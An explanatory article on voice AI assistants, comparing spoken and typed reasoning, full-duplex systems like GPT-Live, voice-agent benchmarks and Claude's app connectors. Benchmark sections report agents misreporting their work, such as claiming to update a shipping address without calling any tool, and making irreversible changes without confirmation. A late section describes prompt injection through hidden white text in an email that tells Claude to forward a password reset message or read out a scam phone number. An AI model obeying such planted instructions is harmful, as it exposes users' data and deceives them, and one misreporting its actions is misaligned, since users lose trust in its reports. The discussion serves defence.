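VERA tested 12 systems and found a gap between their performance in text and by voice. For example, a system that solved 70% of the tasks in text and 40% by voice would have a gap of 30 percentage points. VERA concluded that the problem is probably fundamental, rather than a defect of one product.

They explain the gap by comparing written generation to drafting. A text model can try several approaches and discard the bad ones before it answers. A voice system that has to reply at once can't do this, because it can't take back a sentence the user has already heard. If a user asks which of two job offers to accept, it might begin with "I'd take the first one" and only take that job's worse pension into account while explaining why.

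VERA compares voice models with text models built for accuracy, because a voice model that receives typed questions still favors quick replies. The gap between them therefore includes the effects of both speech and having less time. This is the useful comparison for a Claude user deciding whether to type or talk, but it doesn't show how much a model loses merely because it hears the question instead of reading it.

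*Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) isolates that second effect by giving the same model each question as text and as synthetic speech, then measuring how much of its reasoning ability the model keeps in the spoken version. It tests two small speech models of about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. For comparison, it also tests cascades in which the speech recognizer Whisper passes a transcript to a text model.

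They tried to close the gap through training. For each question, the model generated eight answers, four from the audio and four from the text, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) favored the better ones. This approach assumes that the model can already solve the problem but fails to do so when the question arrives as audio. Using a more capable language model might not be enough to fix this.

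*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, a broader review from May 2026, found that the problem persisted. In one test it covers, models must identify something in a recording, such as the speaker's emotion or the animal making a sound, and then combine that with other knowledge. Models did much worse on these combined questions than on identification alone, and they reasoned much better when given the same kind of problem as text. The survey concludes that these models still reason mainly through text.

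Claude may avoid this weakness. If voice mode is a cascade, as seems likely, Opus reads a transcript and reasons from text, just as it does in chat. Transcription errors and, above all, the short time before it has to speak would still make its answers worse. On the November help page, Anthropic recommends asking the parts of a complex question one at a time, which gives Claude less to work out in each pause.

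Apparently nobody has published a measured comparison of Claude's spoken and typed answers. Reviewers who tried the voice mode recorded impressions and didn't compare answers to hard questions. The successful reminder check in Android Authority tested access to a phone's data, and the same article only predicts that the larger models could handle more complex questions. Kobsik (2026), in *Claude's voice mode now runs on Anthropic's most capable models*, thought OpenAI's and Google's voice modes felt more natural. That impression concerns the flow of the conversation, and a system can sound natural while giving poor advice.

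Ahmed (2026), in *Claude Voice Mode Update Finally Fixes Users' Biggest Complaint*, argues that the light models in voice assistants often fumble complex queries because they don't think for long. The explanation is reasonable, but it gives reason to doubt the headline, because a larger model that also has to answer quickly might still fumble some of those queries.

A simple test could compare Opus's accuracy in voice and text. Someone could ask it 50 questions with known answers, each in a new voice conversation, then paste the saved transcript of each question into a new text chat with the same generation of Opus. Both versions would get the same words, so recognition errors couldn't explain a difference. Running the text version at low and high effort would also help clarify what "fastest version" means. If the spoken answers were about as accurate as the low-effort ones and clearly less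 accurate than the high-effort ones, reduced reasoning would be the likely cause.

Until someone does this, users who need a reliable answer to a hard question can switch to text chat, where Claude can take as long as it needs.

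## How systems that listen while speaking differ

On July 8, 2026, fifteen days before the Claude upgrade, OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's voice feature around GPT-Live, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Engineers call such a system full-duplex, a term from telecommunications. A telephone call is full-duplex because both people can talk at once, while people with walkie-talkies have to take turns.

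OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the two designs that came before GPT‑Live. The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascaded system. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in and produces audio. That model replied sooner and could use the tone and pacing that a transcript leaves out, but it was still turn-based and depended on an end-of-turn detector.

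| | Cascaded system | Turn-based speech-to-speech model | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the answering model receives | A transcript | Audio | Audio |
| What starts a reply | An end-of-turn detector | An end-of-turn detector | The voice model itself |
| Can it speak while the user is talking? | No | No | Yes |
| Where hard reasoning happens | In the language model, before the reply | In the speech model, before the reply | In a second model, during the conversation |

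Other developers had already built both parts of this design. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, cites Moshi, a full-duplex model that the research lab Kyutai released in 2024, and Thinking Machines Lab, which had paired a conversational model with a slower one that reasons in the background. OpenAI brought the combination to a mass audience. It says more than 150 million people use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features each week.

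### How GPT-Live decides when to speak

GPT-Live receives the user's audio continuously while producing its own output. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. If someone says "I'd like to fly on Friday, or maybe..." and stops to think, GPT-Live can stay silent and choose again a moment later, when it has more audio. It can also say "mhmm" while the user continues, or translate a speaker live.

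OpenAI hasn't said how many decisions the model makes per second. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, the company also did not disclose the model's size or structure and published no latency measurements at launch.

OpenAI keeps slow work separate from the audio so that the audio never stalls. Uberti and Malkani write that speech travels between the user and the voice model on its own path, while tools and other models run separately. A ten-second search therefore doesn't interrupt the voice. Long conversations could also stall the audio, because the model can hold only a limited amount of history and shortening it takes time. To avoid this, OpenAI starts a second copy of the model with the shortened history, lets it catch up while the first copy keeps talking, and then switches to it.

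ChatGPT still divides conversations into turns, because it shows a transcript and some of OpenAI's safety and analytics systems are built for separate messages. A server works out whose turn it is from partial transcripts and timing, and it can revise the newest message as more speech arrives. If the assistant murmurs "okay" while the user is talking, the server may leave it out of the transcript, but a real interjection often gets its own message. A turn-based system like Claude's avoids most of this work because each turn has a definite end.

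### How delegation works

GPT-Live's voice models are quick, but the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), a safety document for the launch, reports that both versions are less capable than OpenAI's text model GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence. To compensate, the voice model delegates hard questions and tasks to a stronger model in the background.

Suppose a user asks which of two trains would reach the airport in time for a flight. The voice model detects that the answer needs a search and sends the request to the stronger model. It might say "let me check" and go on talking about luggage while the stronger model looks up the timetables. When the result arrives, the voice model adds it to the conversation. OpenAI says GPT-Live can handle several such tasks at once.

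To save time, OpenAI sets up the background model when the voice session starts, has it process the existing conversation before anyone asks a hard question, and keeps it ready until the session ends. But Uberti and Malkani concede that the voice model "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response". They shortened the wait partly by adjusting how much the background model reasons and how long its output can be, so delegated answers may not get all the reasoning that the stronger model could do.

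ChatGPT users can choose among three levels of reasoning. At launch, Instant used GPT-5.5 Instant in the background, while Medium and High used GPT-5.5 Thinking at the matching effort. The smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, which free users get, could call only GPT-5.5 Instant. The menu resembles Claude's choice of Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, but it changes the background model, while the user keeps talking to the same quick model.

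### What OpenAI's launch results measure

OpenAI compared GPT-Live-1 with Advanced Voice Mode, its own older system. The Batch's article gives these figures for the launch tests:

| Test | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 84.2% | 45.3% |
| BrowseComp, web searches for hard-to-find facts | 75.2% | 0.7% |
| Human raters' preference | 75.7% | – |

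GPT-Live-1 ran at its high reasoning level on GPQA and BrowseComp, and most of its gain on both probably came from GPT-5.5. The voice model passes this kind of work to a background model, and *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* notes that the biggest improvements came on tasks handled this way. OpenAI ran every GPT-Live setting with some version of GPT-5.5 in the background, so the scores don't show what the voice model can do alone. A turn-based system with the same access to GPT-5.5 might have gained nearly as much.

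The older system was also a weak baseline. Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing GPT‑Live* in July that it ran on a model from the GPT-4o era whose knowledge ended in 2024. He had mostly stopped using it because it was too weak for brainstorming. The jump from 45.3% to 84.2% therefore includes about two years of general progress in language models.

The raters' preference is better evidence for the full-duplex design. They judged turn-taking, interruptions, flow, naturalness and overall preference in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. GPT-Live-1 mini won 69.2% of its comparisons even though it could call only the quicker background model, so the preference doesn't seem to depend on the strongest reasoning. But OpenAI had also remastered the voices and replaced the old model, and either change could have swayed the raters.

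### What Full-Duplex-Bench tests

OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers on September 10. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that the model scored 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than GPT-Realtime-2.1, an earlier speech-to-speech model for developers. The benchmark tests whether a voice system speaks at the right moments.

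The benchmark's first version plays recorded or synthetic speech to a system in four situations. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test another full-duplex model, gives the number of samples for each situation.

| Situation | Samples | Should the system take the turn? |
|---|---|---|
| The user pauses but hasn't finished | 353 | No |
| The user is talking, and a brief "mhm" would be fitting | 55 | No |
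| The user finishes | 119 | Yes |
| The user interrupts the system | 200 | Yes |

The score for each situation is a turn-over rate.

**turn-over rate = samples in which the system takes the turn ÷ all samples**

A system that never spoke would have a perfect rate of zero in the first two situations but fail the other two. One that answered after every silence would do well when the user had finished, but it would interrupt when the user had only paused. To do well in all four, a system has to tell whether the user has paused or finished. The rate doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so OpenAI's 30 points reflect conversational timing, not intelligence.

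Version 1.5 adds four situations in which other sound overlaps with the system's speech: the user interrupts, the user says something like "uh-huh", someone else talks to the user, or other speech plays in the background. OpenAI also tested GPT-Live-1 in these situations.

Short samples may make a system look better than it is. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025), a second voice model acted as an examiner and led each system through tasks such as booking a table. All three systems tested got worse at taking turns as the conversations went on. Moshi's score for handling corrections rose from 2.88 to 3.46 out of 5 when the examiner stopped interrupting. These 2025 systems are old by now, but the 30-point gain doesn't show whether GPT-Live avoids the same decline.

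### An independent test of GPT-Live

The best outside evidence comes from *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, November 2026), which played the same synthetic English speech to seven voice systems. The table gives the share of items passed by four of them: GPT-Live, two other commercial systems, and a turn-based cascade with GPT-4o mini as its language model.

| | GPT-Live | GPT-Realtime-2.1 | Gemini Live | Cascade |
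|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits while the user pauses | 77% | 87% | 46% | 0% |
| Replies promptly when the user finishes | 97% | 93% | 96% | 100% |
| Briefly acknowledges a long user turn | 60% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Isn't thrown off by "ok" or "mhm" | 97% | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| Answers a new request after an interruption | 93% | 90% | 100% | 23% |
| **All timing items** | **86%** | **70%** | **77%** | **49%** |
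| **Spoken tasks** | **68%** | **70%** | **72%** | **76%** |

GPT-Live had the best timing. It led GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 16 points, compared with 30 in OpenAI's test, which used different items. The cascade did slightly better than GPT-Live on spoken tasks, such as solving a puzzle or counting down, but with only 50 tasks, the difference is too small to rank the two. It also comes mostly from ten tasks in which the system had to stay quiet while the user thought aloud. The cascade passed all ten automatically because it received each user turn whole. On the other 40 tasks, it passed 28 and GPT-Live passed 27.

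In the same tests, GPT-Live's timing score depended heavily on the internet connection. The test setup delayed its audio by about 1.5 seconds. Using the server's clock instead lowered the score from 86% to 56% and showed that GPT-Live had started speaking in 28 of 30 pauses. The pauses were 1.5 seconds long, so a reply that began during one usually arrived after the user had resumed speaking, and the scoring rule counted that as waiting. On a faster connection, users would hear more of these interruptions.

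The same effect could explain why GPT-Realtime-2.1 seems to interrupt so rarely. It used a half-second silence detector, which should trigger in a 1.5-second pause, but it typically took 1.46 seconds to reply. Many of its replies may have arrived too late to count as interruptions. GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Gemini Live don't report server times, so the researchers couldn't check this.

He and colleagues told the three commercial systems to correct the user's grammar when asked, which may also have made GPT-Live more likely to interrupt. Measured by the server's clock, some of its interruptions were corrections that nobody had requested. When the test did call for a correction within 0.3 seconds of the mistake, every system failed all ten items.

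Claude's voice mode wasn't in the test, and the cascade is a poor substitute for it. The researchers simulated the cascade's timing, and it ended every turn after half a second of silence, so it was certain to fail the pause items. It also didn't listen while speaking, so "mhm" could never disturb it, whereas Claude stops when it hears the user. He and colleagues cite two other cascades, one that spoke in 37.1% of pauses and one that had no silence detector and handled pauses well.

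### Changing an answer after an interruption

The interruptions in InteractionBench were unrelated requests, so the system could drop its old answer and start a new one. But people often interrupt to change their original request, for example by mentioning a smaller budget while the assistant is recommending hotels. The assistant then has to keep the original task and revise its answer.

*EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 conversations. The test program played an interruption at a fixed delay after the assistant began to speak. Human reviewers wrote a list of criteria for each conversation, and a system passed only if it met all of them. None of the four systems passed half the conversations. The pass rates were 48.5% for xAI's Grok Voice Agent, 45.0% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, 26.5% for Amazon's Nova Sonic 2 and 16.5% for Google's Gemini Live.

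The failures followed three patterns:

- **Contextual inertia:** the assistant acknowledges the new information but doesn't use it. In one example, it accepts that the user avoids caffeine and then recommends a drink that contains it.
- **Interruption amnesia:** the assistant forgets an earlier instruction after the interruption, such as giving every time in two time zones.
- **Objective displacement:** the assistant answers the interruption and abandons the original request.

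Amnesia (65) and displacement (64) made up most of Gemini Live's 167 failures, while inertia accounted for nearly half of Nova Sonic's, 73 of 147.

The pass rates are low partly because the researchers kept only conversations in which an automatic checker had flagged a failure by one of the systems, so everyday interruptions are probably easier. A system also failed a conversation if it missed a single criterion, though the systems met between 65% and 86% of the individual criteria.

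The researchers tested whether the interruptions caused the failures by repeating 48 conversations with the same information delivered after the assistant had finished speaking. Failures across the four systems fell from 92 to 55. Part of that drop could be chance, since a system that has failed a task may do better on a second try, but a 40% reduction suggests that interruptions make the task harder.

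EchoChain appeared in April, before GPT-Live, and the OpenAI model it tested dates from August 2025. Nobody seems to have published EchoChain results for GPT-Live or Claude. Claude waits for the whole correction before answering, which may help, but it still has to combine the correction with its unfinished reply.

### How Gemini Live takes turns

Reports conflict on how to classify Google's Gemini Live. Kobsik grouped it with Claude as a turn-based system, *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* described it as capable of continuous conversation, and He and colleagues counted it as full-duplex.

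Google's documentation for developers suggests that each description is partly right. According to the *Live API capabilities guide*, a program streams audio continuously, and by default a voice activity detector finds the speech in it. If the user talks over a reply, the system cancels the reply, discards any tool calls still in progress and keeps only what it had already sent to the user's device. The guide for ADK, Google's toolkit for building agents, also describes the processing as continuous and "not turn-by-turn", although ADK has speech detection on by default.

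Gemini Live listens all the time, but a detector still helps decide when the user's turn starts and ends, so it is closer to a turn-based speech-to-speech model than to GPT-Live. Google's fixes for the consumer app are consistent with this. In December 2025, Android Authority reported that Gemini Live would no longer cut people off during long pauses, and that users could mute the microphone during a reply to avoid interrupting it by accident.

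Google has since added background work to its voice models without removing the turn detector. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) announced two models on September 15. Both can keep talking while a tool runs, and Extended Thinking also reasons in the background at a level the developer sets. *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Extended Thinking scored 82.6 on Artificial Analysis' speech-to-speech index, ahead of GPT-Live-1 paired with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

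These descriptions apply to the models Google offers developers. The Gemini app may differ. In spring 2026 it ran on the older Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which can't continue its response until a tool returns its result.

### Waiting for Claude or talking to a go-between

In Claude's voice mode, the model the user chooses writes every reply. If they pick Opus, Opus answers even the questions that only sound easy. In ChatGPT, the quick voice model, GPT-Live, first has to identify a question as hard and delegate it to another model. "Is it cheaper to lease the car?" could get an instant opinion or a proper calculation, depending on whether GPT-Live delegates it. OpenAI hasn't published how often GPT-Live answers questions it should have delegated.

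The drawback of this directness is that Claude is silent while the chosen model reasons. Results from one Google model show how much accuracy can depend on reasoning time. The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* reports that the model scored 95.9% on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning problems, when it thought at length and took 2.98 seconds to respond. With minimal thinking, it responded in 0.96 seconds but scored 70.5%.

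Delegation reduces that trade-off but doesn't remove it. The stronger model still takes as long as before, but the user hears something in the meantime and can add details or change the subject. This matters much more when the wait is 20 seconds than when it is three.

Filler speech during a wait can itself be annoying. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) describes an experimental system in which a talking model says something like "Let me pull that up" before a second model uses a tool. On *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, which uses recordings of people who hesitate and correct themselves, the system had a high interruption rate because it often said "okay" when the speaker paused. A turn-based competitor did better on some measures because it never called a tool before the user had finished speaking.

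Waiting for the speaker to finish helps when the assistant can change things. If someone says "move the meeting to Tuesday, no, Wednesday", a system that waits has a good chance of hearing the correction before it changes the calendar. Waiting also makes unanswered requests less likely. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, the cascade responded to every request but took about ten seconds on average. Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest system, at 4.25 seconds, but responded to only 78% of requests.

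GPT-Live's access to the user's voice should give it an advantage over a system that reads transcripts. That advantage is limited when the voice model hands a question to a text model, because a worried tone reaches the text model only if something puts it into words. InteractionBench also found little benefit in one simple case, requests that were whispered or shouted, for instance about a sleeping baby. GPT-Live responded suitably to 9 of 10, and the cascade to 8, presumably from the words alone. GPT-Live didn't lower its own voice for any of the five whispered requests.

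The full-duplex design offers more to people who think aloud. Speak, a language-learning company, told OpenAI that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems. The figure comes from a customer and appears in OpenAI's own announcement, but it fits the purpose of the design, since learners often stop to search for a word. Push-to-talk can give Claude's users similar protection from interruptions if they have a hand free.

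A model that can speak at any time can interrupt when the user doesn't want it to. When Willison tested GPT-Live before its release, it interrupted him to laugh at things he hadn't meant as jokes, including a question about where owls hide before dusk. He found this "rude and condescending". After he reported the problem, OpenAI made changes and it happened less often. Claude can misjudge when a user has finished speaking, but its turn-based design prevents it from laughing over them mid-sentence.

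A full-duplex model also has to keep running when nobody is talking, because it is continually deciding whether to speak. A turn-based system can leave its language model idle until the user has said something. OpenAI charges developers $0.05 per minute for GPT-Live-1, and the background model costs extra.

OpenAI lets developers connect GPT-Live-1 to outside models, so a developer could have Claude work out the answers that GPT-Live-1 speaks. OpenAI's sample code has the background agent reply in two short spoken sentences, which suits a conversation but would cut out most of a detailed analysis.

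No independent test appears to have compared Claude's voice mode with GPT-Live. Researchers could make much of the comparison by playing the same recordings to both phone apps over the same connection, then scoring the answers and their timing.

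## How Claude acts in connected apps

A language model produces text, so it needs other software to carry out actions such as changing a calendar. Anthropic calls the link between Claude and an outside service a connector. The user connects an app once, and Claude can then use it in both typed and spoken conversations.

### Connecting an app

To connect Google Calendar, the user opens the connector settings in Claude, selects the app and signs in on Google's own page. Google lists the permissions Claude is requesting. If the user agrees, Google issues a digital key, so Claude never receives the password. The user can cancel the key later from either company's settings. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can access only what the user could already open in that account.

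Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers an app's functions to AI systems as a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of inputs. A tool for rescheduling calendar events, for example, might need the event's ID and its new start and end times. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool and writes a call that contains the inputs. The server carries out the call and returns the result.

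Google runs a separate MCP server for each of its Workspace products and names Claude as one of the applications that can use these servers. Their tools can search email, create drafts and schedule meetings, among other things.

Claude can only do what a connected server's tools allow. If a server has no tool for deleting events, Claude can't delete one, however the user phrases the request. Anthropic has let Enterprise administrators control individual tools since May 28, 2026, so a company could allow Claude to read calendars but not change them.

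### Moving a meeting by 30 minutes

In its July post, Anthropic suggests that users who are running late ask Claude to push back a Google Calendar meeting by 30 minutes. Anthropic hasn't published the tool calls behind this example, but Claude would need to take roughly these steps. The meeting in the table is invented.

| Step | Example | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken request | "Push my budget meeting back half an hour" | The recognizer gets a word wrong |
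| Lookup | Claude requests today's events and finds "Budget review", 3:00 to 3:45 | Two meetings match |
| Proposed change | Claude prepares a call with the event's ID and the new times, 3:30 and 4:15 | One of the times is wrong |
| Permission | The app asks the user to approve the change | The user agrees without checking |
| Result | Google Calendar changes the event and reports success | The call fails |
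| Spoken confirmation | "Done. Your budget review now starts at 3:30." | Claude says this although nothing changed |

The user's sentence leaves out most of what the calendar needs, so Claude has to supply the date, the event's ID and both new times. If Claude changed only the start time, the meeting would shrink to 15 minutes. Some requests are also ambiguous even when Claude hears every word correctly. If the budget meeting is weekly, the user might mean today's meeting or all of them.

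The spoken confirmation is weak evidence that the change happened, because Claude writes it. In a guide to testing voice agents, OpenAI warns that a natural-sounding confirmation doesn't prove that the agent completed the right actions. A user who needs to be sure can open the calendar or ask Claude to look up the meeting again.

### What Claude can read and change

Unlike reading, writing changes something in an app. Some changes, such as an unsent draft, are easy to undo, but a sent email is not. The table combines information from Anthropic's Google help page, as of November 27, 2026, with the examples that Anthropic and Android Authority give for the other apps in voice mode.

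| App | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Search and read email, open attachments | Draft, send, reply, forward, organize with labels |
| Google Calendar | View events, find times when everyone is free | Create, change and delete events, answer invitations |
| Slack | Summarize a thread | No example |
| Notion | No example | Create a document |
| Canva | No example | Turn a conversation into a one-page document |

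The rows for Slack, Notion and Canva list examples, so Claude may be able to do more in those apps. The Notion entry is only an expectation, because Android Authority wrote that Claude "should be able to" create documents there, but its reporter tested only reminders.

Reports differ on whether Claude sends email or only drafts it, mostly because what it could do with email changed during 2026. In a copy of its Gmail documentation from July 12, Anthropic described the connector as read-only and unable to create, send or modify email. In its July 23 post, Anthropic promised that Claude would draft email. Kobsik wrote on July 24 that Claude could "compose and send" email by voice, but wrote "compose and save" later in the same article.

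TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* later reported sending from Gmail as a new ability. By November 27, Claude could send, reply to and forward messages, with the user's approval required by default. Claude most likely could only save Gmail drafts when the voice upgrade came out and became able to send them later.

Claude's support for sending email was further along in Outlook than in Gmail. On July 7, Anthropic added tools for sending email through Microsoft 365, though a company's administrators had to enable them. Some business users could probably send Outlook messages by voice from the first day of the upgrade.

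Anthropic's pages are also inconsistent about Google Calendar. Anthropic states on one documentation page that Claude can't create or change events, which contradicts both the meeting example and the November help page. The documentation page mentions the Ultra plan, which first appears in Anthropic's release notes in November 2026, so someone probably updated the list of plans but not the description of the connector. The help page is the better guide because it is more detailed and matches the July announcement.

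### Delays and missing visuals

Each tool call takes time. In the freight negotiation study, one call added about a second. Moving the meeting takes at least two calls, one to find it and one to change it, so the user might wait two seconds longer than for an ordinary answer, plus the time to approve the change. Anthropic also gives the example of summarizing the day's email and drafting replies to the most critical messages, which could take many more calls. It warns that performance may vary with large mailboxes.

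Anthropic notes on its voice help page that voice mode can't show every result on screen. In text chat, Claude links to the emails, events or documents it used so the user can check them. Someone who is listening without looking at the screen won't see any links, even if the app displays them.

A spoken summary can also leave things out without any sign that they are missing. When Claude reads a Google Drive document, the connector extracts the text and skips embedded images. If a report's main finding is in a chart, Claude may never receive it. Claude also can't access Gmail attachments larger than about 12 MB.

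### Longer tasks by voice

Since Anthropic merged chat with Claude Cowork in late 2026, users have also been able to talk to Claude while it works on a longer task, such as preparing a report, spreadsheet or presentation. Cowork tasks can run on remote servers, so work can continue after the user closes their laptop.

Anthropic says little about how voice works during such a task. The help page doesn't explain whether Claude announces that it has finished, or whether a spoken correction reaches a task already running. If it doesn't, a misheard instruction at the start of a 20-minute job could waste the full 20 minutes. A user can reduce the risk by asking Claude to repeat the assignment before starting.

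### How reliably voice agents complete tasks

The best-known test of voice agents is *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), from the customer service company Sierra. It gave voice models 278 customer service tasks: 114 for a shop, 114 for a phone company and 50 for an airline. A language model with a synthetic voice played the customer. The agents could look up accounts, cancel orders and change bookings, but they had to follow the company's rules.

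To pass a task, an agent had to leave the company's records in the correct state and tell the caller any information the task required. An agent got no credit for a friendly conversation if it failed to make a required change to an order.

The researchers tested each model on clean and realistic calls. The clean calls used American accents, with no background noise or interruptions. The realistic calls added other accents, street noise, gaps in the audio and callers who interrupted or coughed.

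| Voice model | Clean calls | Realistic calls |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok Voice Agent | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 49% | 35% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Live | 31% | 26% |

In text, GPT-5 with reasoning completed 85% of the same tasks, and the older GPT-4.1 without reasoning completed 54%. The best voice model therefore did about as well on clean calls as GPT-4.1 did in text.

Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls and blamed the agent for 77 of them. The agent reasoned badly in 29, misheard something in 26, made something up in 12, and stopped responding or ran out of time in the other 10. One agent told the caller it had updated a shipping address, but it had not called any tool.

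Names and email addresses caused the most trouble. Agents got them wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and an agent that couldn't identify the caller couldn't do anything else. The plain-language summary of *τ-Voice* also mentions agents that made an irreversible change without asking for confirmation.

Accents lowered scores on the shop tasks by ten percentage points on average, but Grok lost 18 points and Gemini only one. The accents were synthetic, so these numbers are a rough guide to how real speakers would fare.

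Claude's users avoid part of this problem because they have already signed in to their apps. They can also avoid dictating an email address, which requires the speech recognizer to get every letter right. If a user says "Reply to Dana's last email," Claude can take the address from the message.

#### Newer scores and newer tests

Voice agents improved quickly. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that the best score rose from 30% for an August 2025 OpenAI model to 67% for an April 2026 xAI model. On November 16, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed Phonic 1 at 79.9%, GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra at 74.5% and Grok Voice 3.0 at 71.6%. By then, the best voice systems were close to the 85% that Sierra gives for strong text models, although the two organizations ran the test separately.

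The voice model GPT-Live-1 scored 74.5% with Astra at medium effort but 59.3% with the cheaper Sol at low effort. Both figures come from a single trial. Since the voice model was the same, the language model behind it and that model's effort level probably explain most of the difference. This suggests that Claude's users should prefer Opus to Haiku for complicated requests in their apps.

In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-Live-1 with Astra ranked first on "Tau3". Victor Barres, who helped create τ-Voice, describes τ³-Bench as a larger collection, released in March 2026, that includes τ-Voice, though the name sounds like a later version of it. The collection also tests whether agents can find information in documents. OpenAI's results cover the three kinds of customer service in τ-Voice and 97 banking tasks.

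The successor is τ-Voice 2.0. Artificial Analysis' *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*, a methodology page in Japanese, dates its adoption to December 2026. The benchmark has 50 tasks for each of the three businesses, and each model attempts each task three times. Its scores aren't comparable with those from the earlier version.

A related test, τ-Entity, covers misheard names and numbers. In each of its 200 tasks, the agent phones a simulated customer to collect one missing detail, such as an email address or the name of a medicine. It makes the call under three sound conditions and passes only if it records the detail correctly every time.

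Voice agents do much better on simple tasks than on these tests. Artificial Analysis also has people try them on everyday requests, such as booking a dental checkup or ordering two pizzas. Gemini 3.8 Live made the correct final tool calls in 93.2% of those conversations but completed only 30.1% of the τ-Voice tasks. Moving one meeting is closer to these everyday requests than to settling a billing dispute under a phone company's rules.

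Long or changing requests remain difficult. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* found that voice agents failed most consistently when speakers corrected themselves or asked for several steps. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 156 scenarios from areas such as banking, travel and healthcare, and the best agent passed 49%.

None of these results includes Claude's voice mode. Ray and colleagues tested only systems from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the November leaderboard lists no Claude system. Artificial Analysis ranks models that take in and produce audio directly, which Claude probably doesn't do. Sierra counts Claude Opus 4.5 among the text models that score about 85%, so Claude's voice mode may start from a strong language model. Recognition errors and shorter reasoning would lower that score by an unknown amount. Sierra's software can test cascaded systems, but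 the company hasn't published a comparison with speech-to-speech models.

### Instructions hidden in an email

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in content that an AI will read. Suppose a user asks Claude to summarize the day's email. One message looks like an invoice but also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the latest password reset message and forward it to a stranger. The user can't see the instruction, but Claude may receive it with the rest of the email.

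The attack can work because the user's request and the email both reach the model as text. Developers can mark the email as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions in it. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but some may still work, and an attacker can keep trying different wording.

For this reason, even a low success rate can be a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

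**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each email had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The 1% rate is an illustration, not a measurement of Claude.

The damage an attacker could do through Claude depends on which tools Claude can use. When Claude could only save drafts in Gmail, an attacker who got it to write a message still needed the user to send it. Now that Claude can send and forward email, an attacker could get it to send private information out of the mailbox, which makes permission requests much more important.

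### What a permission request protects against

Anthropic wrote in July that Claude would ask for permission before using a connected tool. As of late November, Claude asks by default before each action it takes for the user, but in a setting called Auto mode, it can act without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organization requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

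Users who want to approve actions themselves can choose Manual mode or, where the option exists, set a tool to "Always ask". On Team and Enterprise plans, owners decide whether members can let certain actions run without approval. Anthropic's voice help page says that connected tools work the same way in voice mode as in text chat, so these settings presumably apply in both.

A permission request gives the user a chance to stop an action they never wanted. Someone who has asked only for a summary should be suspicious if Claude asks to forward a password reset message. The user can also catch an honest mistake, such as Claude choosing the wrong meeting or the wrong contact named Dana.

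Requiring the user's approval for tool use can't protect them from a false answer. Hidden text in an email might lead Claude to say that the user's bank has detected fraud and to read out the attacker's phone number. Claude has already fetched the email and doesn't need another tool to speak, so the user isn't asked to approve the answer.

Requests are also harder to judge by ear. On a screen, the user can compare the recipient's full address with the one they expect. A voice might say only "Dana Reid", so the user can't tell whether the address is correct. Hearing the whole of a 300-word email would take about two minutes at a normal speaking rate. Many people would settle for a summary, but the same model writes both the summary and the email, so an attack that influenced one could influence the other.

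Anthropic's voice help page doesn't explain whether the user approves an action by speaking or by tapping. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* states that ChatGPT users on phones and the web must approve actions on the screen and can't do so by speaking. This is inconvenient for someone who is cooking, but it prevents the mistake of the freight agents that treated a stray "ok" as agreement to a deal.

People may also get tired of permission requests and turn them off. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) report that more than 70% of users of its health feature let ChatGPT use their connected health data without asking each time. Letting an assistant read health data is less risky than letting it send email, but users who dislike repeated requests may be tempted to allow both without being asked.

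Important messages are safest when Claude saves a draft during the conversation and the user then reads and sends it from a screen. Small calendar changes need less care because the user can usually reverse them.

### Whether app access set Claude apart

Kobsik wrote on July 24 that tool integration was Claude's advantage over its competitors. He found that Anthropic was then the only provider that let users compose and save an email directly from a voice conversation. Claude did have a lead over ChatGPT on phones. When GPT-Live launched on July 8, the technology news site Thurrott (2026) reported that the new models didn't yet support connected apps or plugins (OpenAI's name for add-ons that can include app connections).

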